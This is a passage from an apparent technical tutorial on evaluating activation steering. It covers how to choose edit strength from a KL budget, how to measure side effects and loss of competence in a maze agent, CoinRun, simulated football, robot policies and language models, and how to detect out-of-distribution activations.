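where *s* is the sign, +1 or −1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector. With α = 0.1, the edit is always a tenth as long as the activations it changes. Their sweep ran from 0.03 to 0.20. This removes the arbitrary units, but it doesn't guarantee equal effects. Later layers may ignore one direction and respond violently to another of the same length.

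### A budget for the change in policy

Poupart and colleagues set the strength by its effect on the policy. They choose a limit ε for the average action KL, which measures how far the edited action probabilities move from the base policy's, and calculate the strength that should reach that limit.

The calculation relies on the KL being approximately quadratic for small edits. Write π_α for the policy when the edit adds αv to the activations *h*, let g(a) be the gradient of ln π(a) with respect to *h*, and let H(a) be its matrix of second derivatives. Then

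ln π_α(a) − ln π(a) ≈ α g(a)ᵀv + ½α² vᵀH(a)v

and the KL is minus the average of this over the base policy's actions. The first term averages to zero, because Σ π(a) g(a) is the gradient of Σ π(a), which always equals 1. Differentiating Σ π(a) g(a) = 0 once more gives

Σ π(a) H(a) = −Σ π(a) g(a) g(a)ᵀ

The sum on the right, without its minus sign and averaged over observations, is the Fisher matrix F. Substituting it gives

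KL ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

and setting this equal to ε gives

α = √( 2ε / vᵀFv )

The number vᵀFv is the curvature of the KL in the direction of the vector. With a KL budget of 0.1 nats and a curvature of 0.8, the strength is √(2 × 0.1 / 0.8) = 0.5. Halving the strength would cut the KL to a quarter.

For a softmax policy, the curvature is the variance, over the policy's own actions, of how fast each logit changes with the strength. In the toy network with cheese on the left, the cheese vector changes the logit of "left" by 2 per unit and leaves the others alone. "Left" has a probability of 0.665, so the curvature is 4 × 0.665 × 0.335, or 0.89. The approximation compares with the exact KL as follows:

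| Strength | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| +0.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| +1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| +2 | 1.78 | 0.94 |

The formula works well at half strength but poorly at +2, where "left" is already almost certain and its probability can hardly rise further. It also predicts the same KL for both signs, which can't be right for one-sided vectors such as the two from the maze.

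An evaluator can estimate the curvature without computing the matrix. In their chess experiments, Poupart and colleagues applied each edit at strengths of ±0.001, measured the resulting KL and calculated the curvature from it. A curvature of 0.8 would produce a KL of 0.0000004, so the calculation needs high numerical precision.

Layers can be compared fairly when they are given the same KL budget. With a budget of 0.1, vectors in only the first block of the chess network raised the log-probability of the correct move by 0.42 nats, while vectors in only the last block raised it by 0.15 nats. A difference in units can't explain this gap, though it could explain a gap measured with the Heist constants.

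The KL of combined edits can differ from the sum of their budgets. Each of the three chess vectors had a budget of 0.1, but together they produced a KL of 0.69. Under the quadratic approximation, three vectors with unrelated effects on the policy would give 0.3, and three with identical effects would give 0.9, because tripling the strength multiplies the KL by nine. The measured value suggests that the three vectors change the policy in rather similar ways. Anyone who combines vectors should measure the combined KL and scale the vectors down if it is too high.

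### The two-route gridworld

Poupart and colleagues' gridworld tests whether a better choice of strength can rescue a poor vector. In the main comparison, they chose each method's strength on separate validation episodes. The table gives the probability of the upper route when they steered towards it and of the lower route when they steered the other way:

| Method | Upper route | Lower route |
|---|---|---|
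| No edit | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer (gradient of a classifier) | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning the weights | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The methods that contrast activations from the two routes all produce behavior close to that of the unedited policy. Activations at the fork are identical in runs that take either route, so the contrast there is h − h = 0, and scaling it by any strength cannot create a preference for either route.

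The new method works because the gradients differ even where the activations don't. Suppose one upper-route run scores +1 and one lower-route run scores −1. The fork's contribution to the vector is then proportional to

∇ ln π(up) − ∇ ln π(down) = ∇( z(up) − z(down) )

which is the direction in activation space that raises the logit difference between the two actions fastest. With just these two runs as data, the method still raised the upper route to 0.82, while the difference of averages left it at 0.40. Unlike the maze vectors, this vector works in both directions.

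The new method edits both hidden layers of the small network, while the contrastive ones edit only the second. The extra layer doesn't explain the difference in results, because editing only the second layer still gave 0.81 in a separate test. The selected strengths for the new vector averaged 0.42 across repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For K-Steer in the two-run test, they averaged 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.42. When no strength has much effect, which one looks best depends on noise, so a selected strength that varies widely between repetitions is a sign that the vector may not work.

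In another test, Poupart and colleagues used the formula to scale each edit to a KL of 0.1 instead of running a sweep. Policy gradient steering reached 0.80 and fine-tuning reached 0.83. ReFT, which learns a compact change to the activations, reached 0.77, and LoRA, which learns a compact change to the weights, reached 0.75. The standard deviations were 0.03 to 0.07, so these results are weak evidence for any ranking of the four methods. They do show that a strength calculated without looking at the behaviour can work nearly as well as one chosen by a sweep.

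### When the KL budget misleads

The measured KL was within 0.01 of the target for three of the four methods. For LoRA it averaged 0.138, with a standard deviation of 0.097, because one of the fitted edits had curvature close to zero. The formula divides by the curvature, so a value near zero produces a very large strength.

A strength calculated from the curvature of the KL at zero can easily overshoot the KL budget when the policy is confident. Suppose the mouse steps towards the cheese with probability 0.999 and otherwise towards the corner, and a vector lowers the log-odds of the cheese step by 1 per unit of strength. The curvature is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, so a budget of 0.1 gives a strength of about 14. That strength takes the log-odds from 6.9 to −7.2, and the actual KL is about 7.2, more than 70 times the budget. The formula uses only the curvature at zero strength, where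 the policy hardly responds, so it doesn't account for the reversal at higher strengths.

The evaluator can catch this by measuring the actual KL at the calculated strength. If the KL exceeds the budget, the evaluator can reduce the strength and measure again until the KL is within it. Poupart and colleagues propose this as an extension. It needs only forward passes on recorded observations, so there is little reason to skip it.

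A harder problem is that the budget applies to the KL averaged over states. In the gridworld, this average was about 0.11 at the strengths chosen by validation, but the published action probabilities imply a KL of about 0.31 at the fork and close to zero on several other squares. In this case the concentration is desirable, because the fork is where the agent should choose a different action.

The same averaging can hide a harmful change. If an edit lowers the probability of stepping towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 on one square, and the remaining probability goes to stepping towards the corner, the KL on that square is about 2.4. In a maze with 100 open squares, an edit could reverse the agent's choice in this way on four squares and still stay within an average budget of 0.1. Evaluators who use a KL budget should therefore also report the largest KL on any single state and check the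 agent's behavior there.

An edit can also stay within the budget and still be ineffective, as the random vector was in simulated football. The budget is most useful for choosing a starting strength and comparing methods on equal terms. A short sweep around that strength, scored on whole episodes, can then determine the final value.

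## Measuring the loss of general competence

Suppose an evaluator runs the maze agent once in each of 100 mazes without an edit, then once more in the same mazes with the cheese vector subtracted. Here are some invented results:

| | Cheese first | Corner first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Edit | 10 | 60 | 30 |

After the edit, the mouse eats the cheese in 60 fewer mazes but reaches the corner in only 35 more. The number of episodes in which it reaches neither rises by 25. An evaluator who counts only uneaten cheese would credit the edit with all 60. Leaving out the "neither" column would be just as misleading, because the corner's share of the episodes in which the mouse reaches either place rises from 26% (25 of 95) to 86% (60 of 70).

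These totals don't show which mazes the new failures come from, but a maze-by-maze comparison does. Both of the following edits would produce the totals above:

| Result without edit | Mazes | Edit A: cheese / corner / neither | Edit B: cheese / corner / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 70 | 10 / 36 / 24 | 10 / 50 / 10 |
| Corner | 25 | 0 / 24 / 1 | 0 / 10 / 15 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 5 |

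Edit A causes nearly all its new failures in mazes where the mouse used to eat the cheese. Edit B redirects the mouse more often, but it also stops the mouse from reaching the corner in 15 of the 25 mazes where it did so before the edit. Losing interest in cheese would not explain those 15 failures, so Edit B has clearly damaged the agent.

Edit A is harder to judge because, as Mini and colleagues observed, even the unedited mouse sometimes heads for the top right but stops short of the corner. A mouse that ignores the cheese as intended might do the same, and the evaluator would count it as reaching neither the cheese nor the corner. Further tests can distinguish this case from damage.

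### Tasks the edit should leave alone

The most direct test of competence uses tasks where a well-targeted edit should make no difference. For the cheese vector, these include mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner. A mouse that can navigate should reach the cheese in these mazes whether or not it cares about cheese, so they can't show which goal it prefers. If the steered mouse stops reaching the cheese, it has either lost some of its ability to navigate or begun to avoid cheese. Watching a few episodes should show which.

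The evaluator can also subtract a cheese vector in mazes where the cheese is far from where it was when the vector was computed. The vector has little or no intended effect there, so any change in behaviour is a side effect.

A second edit can also test for damage from the first, because a badly damaged network would be unlikely to respond normally to another edit. Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. In the maze they show, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the extreme top right. They say this sometimes happens, but give no success rate.

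Path length can reveal damage even when the agent still reaches a destination. In a maze, the evaluator divides the number of steps taken by the length of the shortest path to where the mouse ended up, so that a trip to the corner isn't penalised for being longer than a trip to the cheese. The comparison should include only mazes where the mouse reaches a destination both with and without the edit. Otherwise, an edit that makes the mouse fail in all the difficult mazes could appear to make it more efficient.

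In the two-route gridworld of Poupart and colleagues, both routes take at least four steps. Steering raised the average number of wasted steps by half, from 0.36 to 0.54, although it made the average path only 4% longer. COAST averaged 4.61 steps in total and hardly changed which route the agent took. It seems to have made the agent clumsier for almost no benefit, although its path lengths varied a lot between repetitions.

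A count of time-outs doesn't show what the mouse was doing when time ran out. It may have been standing still, pacing between two squares or moving slowly towards the corner. Extending the time limit identifies the slow mice, because they will eventually reach the corner. The evaluator can also record how many different squares the mouse visits in its last 50 steps.

Reward is a good measure of competence only if the edit isn't meant to change the behavior that earns reward. The maze agent earns 10 for eating the cheese and nothing for reaching the corner, so steering it to the corner lowers its average reward from 7 to 1 in the example, and a perfect edit would lower it to 0. Reward is more useful when the edit targets the style of play, such as making a football team pass more often when the reward depends on goals.

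### Removing the cheese from the maze

A mouse steered to ignore cheese should behave as it would in a maze with no cheese. An evaluator can therefore remove the cheese from the image, run the unsteered policy, and use the result as a reference. To keep the scores comparable, the episode should end if the mouse steps on the square where the cheese was.

In the example, the edited mouse reached neither destination in 30 mazes. If the unedited mouse also fails in 26 of the 100 cheese-free mazes, at most a few of the edited mouse's failures look like damage from the edit. If the unedited mouse fails in only 6, the edit is probably responsible for about 24 failures.

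Mini and colleagues made this comparison with arrow maps instead of whole episodes, mapping the differences between the unedited policy in a maze without cheese and the edited policy in the same maze with cheese. The two policies behaved equivalently in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7 or a few other mazes. They conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to the vector's effect but does not fully describe it.

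The subtraction is exact at the starting square, so the mismatch in seed 7 must come from squares further along. Episodes can therefore start well and go wrong later.

A picture for each maze doesn't show how common such mismatches are. One way to measure them is to compare three policies on the same squares: the base policy π, the edited policy π′ and the base policy in the cheese-free maze, π₀. With TV as the total variation distance, averaged over squares, the evaluator can calculate

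R = TV(π′, π₀) / TV(π, π₀)

R is 0 if the edit has exactly the same effect on the policy as removing the cheese. It is 1 if the edited policy is as far from the cheese-free policy as the unedited one is, and above 1 if the edit increases that distance. For example, if removing the cheese shifts 0.60 of the probability at the decision square and the edited policy differs from the cheese-free one by 0.06, R is 0.1 on that square. The ratio is meaningless in mazes where the cheese makes almost no difference, so those mazes need a plain average of TV(π′, π₀).

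Every training maze contained cheese, so the cheese-free maze used as a reference is unfamiliar to the network, and the unedited mouse may behave oddly in it. A close match with the reference shows that the edit does little besides hide the cheese, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviour is competent.

### Counting failures by cause

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) combined a reference of this kind with a detailed count of failures. They used PPO to train an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels where the agent has to jump over buzzsaws, dodge moving enemies and collect a coin at the end. The agent's network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* later followed this design for the Heist agent.

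Hilton and colleagues identified features inside the network that respond to particular hazards. They edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to buzzsaws in one version and to left-moving enemies in another. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit each time it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws. Their edits permanently changed the weights rather than the activations, but the same test works for both.

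| Share of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Left-moving enemy | Right-moving enemy | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the rates of other failures about the same. If the edit had damaged the agent's general ability to jump or see, collisions with enemies should have risen too. The total failure rate of 13% doesn't show which kinds of failure increased.

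Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. This seems accurate for the buzzsaw edit, but less clearly so for the edit targeting left-moving enemies. After that edit, the number of levels with collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97, far too large an increase to be chance. Enemies can change direction, so some of the 97 may have been moving left when the agent should have reacted to them. The edit may also have partly blinded the agent to all enemies. Recording each enemy's direction a few frames before the collision would help distinguish these explanations.

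The run with invisible buzzsaws shows how completely the edit blinded the agent. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the rate of buzzsaw failures 31.8 percentage points above the original agent's, while the edit raised it 12.4 points, or 39% as much. Repeating the editing procedure increased this to at most about 50% before other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The maze network similarly tracks cheese outside the eleven known channels.

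Counting failures by cause can mislead, because an agent that hits a buzzsaw early in a level never meets the enemies further on. Hitting more buzzsaws can therefore make an agent look better at dodging enemies. One correction is to leave out the levels that ended at a buzzsaw. The original agent then fails 36 of 9,963 levels (0.36%), and the agent blind to buzzsaws fails 29 of 8,724 (0.33%), which still shows no sign of damage. With so few failures, the data can't rule out that the edit made other failures up to about 50% more common, but that would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate.

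### More passes, but how many goals?

It isn't always possible to change the world in a way that mimics the edit. Nobody can remove an object from a football pitch to make a team pass more, so an evaluator has to judge competence by how well the team plays. Here are fuller results from the simulated football test of Poupart and colleagues, from July 2026:

| | Pass attempts | Completed passes | Share completed | Goal difference |
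|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 12.8 | 6.0 | 47% | 0.20 ± 0.45 |
| Random vector | 17.8 | 5.6 | 31% | −0.20 ± 0.84 |
| Fitted vector | 64.0 | 29.8 | 47% | −0.40 ± 1.14 |

The figures are averages per match, and the numbers after ± are standard deviations between matches. The shares are calculated from the averages.

The steered team tries five times as many passes as the unsteered team and completes the same proportion of them, so it doesn't seem to be kicking the ball at random. With the random vector, the team also tries more passes but completes a smaller share.

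The extra passing seems to have lowered the goal difference, but the evidence comes from very few matches. The means and standard deviations are consistent with five matches per condition. Without the edit, the results must have been four draws and a one-goal win. With the fitted vector, they must have been a two-goal loss, a one-goal loss, two draws and a one-goal win. A single different result could have removed much of the gap.

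The standard error of the difference between two averages is

SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

where *s* is the standard deviation and *n* the number of matches in each condition. Here it is √(0.45²/5 + 1.14²/5), or about 0.55 goals. Allowing for the small samples, the 95% interval for the change in goal difference runs from about −2.0 to +0.8. The data are compatible with a disastrous loss of ability and with a useful improvement.

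The same five matches are enough to show that passing increased, because passes are frequent and the effect is large. The interval for the rise in completed passes is also wide, from about 4 to 43, but it lies entirely above zero. Goals are rare and a single one can decide a match, so a change in results is harder to detect.

Other experiments in the same paper confirm that goal difference is a noisy measure. An unsteered team playing against a copy of itself should have an average goal difference near zero, apart from any advantage of playing on one side. In several tests of passing, the unsteered team's average ranged from −0.8 to +0.2. This one-goal spread is larger than the supposed effect of steering. In one of these tests, the steered teams had better goal differences than the unsteered team.

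Detecting a true fall of 0.6 goals with 80% probability would take about 33 matches per condition, if the standard deviations above are right. A fall of 0.3 goals would take about 130, because halving the effect quadruples the number of matches. Evaluators who can't run that many matches could count more frequent events, such as lost possession, although a team that loses the ball less often doesn't necessarily win more. The same policy loses the ball about 91 times per match, with a standard deviation of 13, so even a few matches would reveal a large change.

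### Robots that keep succeeding

Studies of robots in 2026 have measured side effects mainly by how often the robot still completes its task. The policies in these studies learned mostly by imitation. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model built by training a pretrained vision-language model on robot demonstrations, then fine-tuned separately for each group of tasks. Reinforcement learning is used only later, in one of the controllers that set the steering strength.

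The experimenters picked ten neurons associated with words for motion, such as "up" and "forward", and overwrote their activations to make the robot arm move higher or faster. They compared fixed values of 5, 10 and 20 with CTRL-STEER, their name for steering with either of the two adaptive controllers. The feedback controller responds to the gap between the current and desired height or speed. PPO trains the other controller, separately for each task, to maximise a mixture of height or speed and task success. These are the averages over four groups of simulated tasks:

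| Strength | Success, steering height | Average height | Success, steering speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| Feedback controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Controller trained with PPO | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

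The fixed value of 20 ruined the robot's performance. The adaptive controllers avoided this, but they barely changed the arm's average height and speed. Averages may be a poor measure, since the arm has to slow down and descend to grasp things, so the paper also reports how far the arm exceeds 20 cm/s during fast movements. The excess averages 3.0 cm/s without steering, 4.2 cm/s at a fixed value of 20, and 3.0 cm/s with either controller. On these tasks, the controllers seem to have preserved success largely by not steering much.

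The robot succeeds more often with the PPO controller than without steering, but this doesn't show that steering for height or speed is harmless. The controller was rewarded for completing the task, so it could learn to use the ten neurons for that purpose, regardless of the effect on the robot's height or speed.

A second set of simulated pick-and-place tasks gives better evidence for adaptive strength. The unsteered robot moved at 16.9 cm/s and succeeded 40% of the time. A fixed steering strength of 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm/s but cut success to 14.9%. The PPO controller reached 21.4 cm/s with 48.9% success, so it made the robot faster without making it fail more often.

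*DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane et al., 2026) steered two other robot policies, SmolVLA and π0.5. Both learned by flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise step by step into actions like those in its training data. Both were also trained further on the simulated tasks used in the tests. To slow a robot down, the method collects activations from its slowest and fastest movements, works out a mapping from the fast group to the slow group, and moves each new activation part of the way along it (halfway by default). A classifier switches the edit off when the robot is already moving slowly.

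Slowing the robot reduced its success rate only a little. On long tasks, the rate fell from 96% to 90% while the average speed dropped significantly. Going more than halfway along the mapping slowed the robots further but made them fail more often, and SmolVLA's success rate began to fall earlier than π0.5's. Changing how much the arm moves up and down reduced success more than changing its speed. In one group of tasks, the robot has to lift objects into a basket, and when the edit reduced its vertical movement, the gripper stayed too low to clear the rim.

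The basket failures differ from those of a mouse that can't find its way, because even a healthy robot would fail if it were forbidden to lift its arm. To separate these failures from damage, an evaluator could run the unedited policy in a simulator that limits the arm's height, a control equivalent to removing the cheese. Failures that also occur under this limit come from the requested behaviour, and only the edited policy's additional failures count against the edit.

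### A matrix of side effects

The tests so far cover side effects that the evaluator thought to look for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically in three language models. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as being concise, taking initiative and disclosing uncertainty. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the intended behaviour. The researchers then measured how each of these vectors affected all 67 behaviours, producing a cross-effect matrix with a row for each vector and a column for each behaviour.

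To fill in a row, they first found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text. They chose five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generated four answers at each strength for each of 96 prompts. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on every behaviour. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line through the 20 scores. Its slope is

β = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

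where the sums run over the 20 answers, α is the strength, ᾱ is its average and *s* is the score. The entry in the matrix is the average slope over the 96 prompts. To compare vectors with different ranges, they multiplied it by the width of the range, which gives the total change in score from one end to the other.

With thousands of entries, some would look significant by chance. Ong and colleagues therefore tested whether each average slope differed from zero, given how much the slopes varied between prompts, and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Between 33% and 50% of the side effects were significant after this correction. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

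Side effects often weren't symmetric. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign, where steering towards the first increased the second but steering towards the second reduced the first. In one model, for example, steering towards thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. An evaluator therefore can't infer the effect of one vector from the effect of another. A similarity score between the two vectors can't capture this difference either, because it is the same whichever vector is applied.

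A small matrix would suit the maze agent. Its rows could be the cheese vector, the top-right vector and a few random vectors. Its columns could be the shares of episodes that end at the cheese, at the corner or at neither, the path-length ratio, and the results on mazes where the edit should make no difference.

Fitting a straight line requires more care for competence than for style. Suppose the mouse fails in 20%, 5%, 2%, 5% and 20% of mazes at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The fitted slope is zero because failures rise equally in both directions. Fitting separate lines for negative and positive strengths would reveal the damage, but these can still understate damage that appears suddenly at high strength, as it did when the maze agent's behaviour became disordered. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line, but they had already excluded the strengths at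 which the text broke down.

### Why a single score can mislead

Ranking edits by a single number that combines success and damage can give badly wrong results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The study tested language models that use tools, including a code executor for arithmetic. The experimenters sometimes replaced the executor's output with a false number and counted how often the model gave that number as its answer.

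To reduce this, they computed the difference between a model's average activations after false and after correct outputs. They added this vector from the first tool output onwards and tested it on 100 new problems. For the model Qwen3-30B, the results were as follows:

| Strength | Tool correct: right answer | Tool false: false number adopted | Tool false: right answer | Tool false: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
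| 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% | 19% |
| +0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| +0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| +1 | 10% | 3% | 2% | 95% |

At a strength of +1, the model almost never adopts a false number from the tool, but it has also mostly lost the ability to report any number correctly. It gets only 10% of problems right when the tool is correct, and it gives no usable answer in 38% of the runs with false outputs. At −1, adoption of false numbers also falls, to 27%, and the share of right answers falls to zero. When both directions of a vector reduce the unwanted behaviour, damage to the model is a likely explanation.

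The other two models also lost accuracy with correct tools at +1. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 100% to 24%, while its adoption of false numbers fell only from 28% to 23%. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 100% to 87%, and its adoption of false numbers fell only from 46% to 31%.

Suppose an evaluator scores each steering strength by averaging two numbers: the share of false outputs the model doesn't adopt, and its accuracy with correct tools. For Qwen3-30B, the scores are 71 without steering, 77.5 at +0.25, 79.5 at +0.5 and 53.5 at +1. The best score is at +0.5, although the model then gives fewer right answers to problems with false outputs than it did without steering. The result also depends on the weights. If the evaluator gives the first number three quarters of the weight, the best score is at +1, where the model is nearly useless.

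A combined score can also give the same value to very different edits. In the maze, an evaluator might take the number of episodes in which the mouse reaches the corner first and subtract the number in which it reaches neither goal. The edit at the start of this section scores 60 − 30 = 30. An edit that sends the mouse to the corner in 32 mazes, to the cheese in 66 and to neither in 2 also scores 30. Lowering the strength might help the first edit, which is powerful but harmful, while raising it might help the second, which is weak but almost harmless.

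It is safer to set a limit on acceptable damage before running the test, then choose the most successful edit within that limit. The limit should apply separately to each ability that matters, so that gains in one can't offset losses in another. An edit meets the limit only if the whole confidence interval for the damage lies below it. Finding no significant damage isn't enough, because a test on five football matches would rarely detect any. If the limit is one new failure per 100 mazes where the edit should make no difference, even an edit that causes no new failures must be tested on about 380 such mazes to meet it, by the Wilson interval.

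## Checking whether activations have left their normal range

An edit can steer the mouse well and still produce activations that the unedited network never produces on ordinary inputs (out-of-distribution activations). Training did not expose the later layers to such activations, so their response is hard to predict. It may be sensible, as it often is in the maze, or it may come from a part of the network that plays no role in the agent's normal decisions.

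### Ordinary numbers in an unfamiliar combination

Activations can be out of distribution even when each number is ordinary. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example with four activations, where the decision depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

In the unedited network, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel, and only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. One input gives the activations (1, 1, 1, 1), for which y is 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), for which y is −1. Copying h₂ from the second input into the first changes the activations to (1, 3, 1, 1), which lowers y to −1 and flips the decision. An experimenter might conclude that h₂ determines the decision, although it normally has no effect. Both 1 and 3 are ordinary values of h₂, but h₂ is never 3 when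 h₁ is 1.

Grant and colleagues also prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary values of two activations fill a disc of radius r around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only convex shape for which combining coordinates this way never gives a point outside the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For the ordinary values to form such a box, each activation's range would have to be the same whatever the values of the others, which is unlikely in a trained network.

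### Checks from cheap to expensive

Every check needs a record of normal activations. For the maze agent, an evaluator can put the mouse on each open square of a few thousand mazes, run the unedited network and save the activations at the layer that steering edits. It helps to leave some of these mazes out of the record and use them to measure how far normal activations from a new maze usually fall from it.

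The check that needs the least computation compares each edited activation with a limit taken from its own recorded values, such as their 99.9th percentile. The maze layer has 32,768 activations, so about 33 of them exceed that limit on an average unedited observation. A few values over the limit are therefore weak evidence of an abnormal activation unless they are far above anything in the record. This check would catch a value of +5.5 in channel 55, but it would miss the copied h₂.

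To catch unusual combinations, the evaluator can use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the mean relative to how the activations normally vary together:

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Here μ is the mean of the recorded activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. For two activations *x* and *y* with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, it becomes

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

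With a correlation of 0.9, three pairs of values compare as follows:

| Activations | Plain distance from the mean | D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8.94 |

If the activations follow a normal distribution, 95% of pairs have a D below 2.45. The pair (2, 2) is within that limit. The pair (1, −1) is well outside it, even though its values are closer to the mean, because the two activations usually rise and fall together and so rarely have opposite signs.

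A covariance matrix for 32,768 activations has more than a billion entries, and it has no inverse unless the record contains more observations than activations. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems in language models by applying principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the recorded activations vary most. The limit is the 95th percentile of the distances for examples of the target behaviour. At each step, the method steers with the largest strength that keeps the edited activations within the limit or, if no strength does, the one that comes closest. In the two-activation example, starting from the mean with a limit of 2.45, this would allow a strength of 2.39 for the vector (1, 1) but only 0.55 for (1, −1). Staying in range need not make steering less effective. Averaged over seven datasets, the method steered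 more successfully than either of two fixed strengths on all six language models tested.

PCA discards the directions in which the recorded activations hardly vary, so it can miss an edit that pushes activations out of their normal range along those directions. The evaluator should therefore also measure the discarded part of the edited activations and compare it with the discarded part of ordinary ones.

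The Mahalanobis distance also works poorly when the recorded activations don't form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If they form a ring, the centre of the ring has a D of 0, although no recorded activation lies near it. The distance to the nearest recorded activation is large there, so it detects this case. It takes more computation, because it requires comparing each edited activation vector with the whole record. It also needs a baseline from the held-out mazes, because with so many dimensions even ordinary activations can be far from their nearest neighbour.

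Activations in language models can follow curved paths. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model to move the centre of its bell-shaped prediction distribution from 300 to 500. Steering in a straight line moved the centre but made the distribution much too wide, while steering along the curved path of the model's natural activations kept its shape. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday.

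The evaluator can repeat all these checks in later layers. An edit can produce unusual activations where it is made that disappear in later layers, because a step that sets negative numbers to zero turns both −1 and −5 into 0. An edit can also produce activations that look normal at first but lead to unusual ones later. *TrustMix* (2026) gives some support for checking several layers, although it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than edits. In deeper networks, intermediate layers gave a better warning signal than the last layer alone. The evaluator can also list the units that are zero throughout the record but become active under the edit.

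### The cheese vector from square to square

On the mouse's starting square s₀, subtracting the cheese vector *v* gives exactly the activations for the same maze without cheese:

h(cheese, s₀) − v = h(cheese, s₀) − [ h(cheese, s₀) − h(no cheese, s₀) ] = h(no cheese, s₀)

These activations come from a real image, so they can't be an impossible combination. They may still be unfamiliar, because every training maze contained cheese. On any other square *s*, the subtraction leaves an error:

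h(cheese, s) − v = h(no cheese, s) + e(s)

e(s) = [ h(cheese, s) − h(no cheese, s) ] − [ h(cheese, s₀) − h(no cheese, s₀) ]

The error is how much the cheese's effect on the activations changes when the mouse moves from s₀ to *s*. Suppose that, with the mouse at the start, an activation is 0.6 with cheese and −0.2 without it, so its entry in the vector is 0.8. When the mouse stands next to the cheese, the activation is 0.3 with cheese and still −0.2 without it. Subtracting 0.8 at the start gives −0.2, the normal value without cheese, but subtracting it next to the cheese gives −0.5, which may never occur naturally.

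At the edited layer, a point in the image can influence a block of at most about 10×10 cells in each channel's 16×16 grid. The error can therefore be nonzero only in cells that both the cheese and the mouse can influence, with the mouse either at the start or on its current square. Ten cells cover about 15 squares of the 25×25 maze, so the subtraction should still be exact if the cheese is farther than that from both mouse positions, horizontally or vertically. The error should be a bigger problem as the mouse approaches the cheese, and in small mazes, where the two are never far apart. In seed 7, a 5×5 maze, Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese. That fits the explanation, but one maze is weak evidence.

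An evaluator can measure the error e(s) directly with one extra forward pass per square, on an image with the mouse in the same place and no cheese. The error is the difference between those activations and the edited ones. Plotting its size on a map of the maze would show where the edit no longer matches the effect of removing the cheese, and whether the mouse's behaviour goes wrong on the same squares.

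### How far successful edits go

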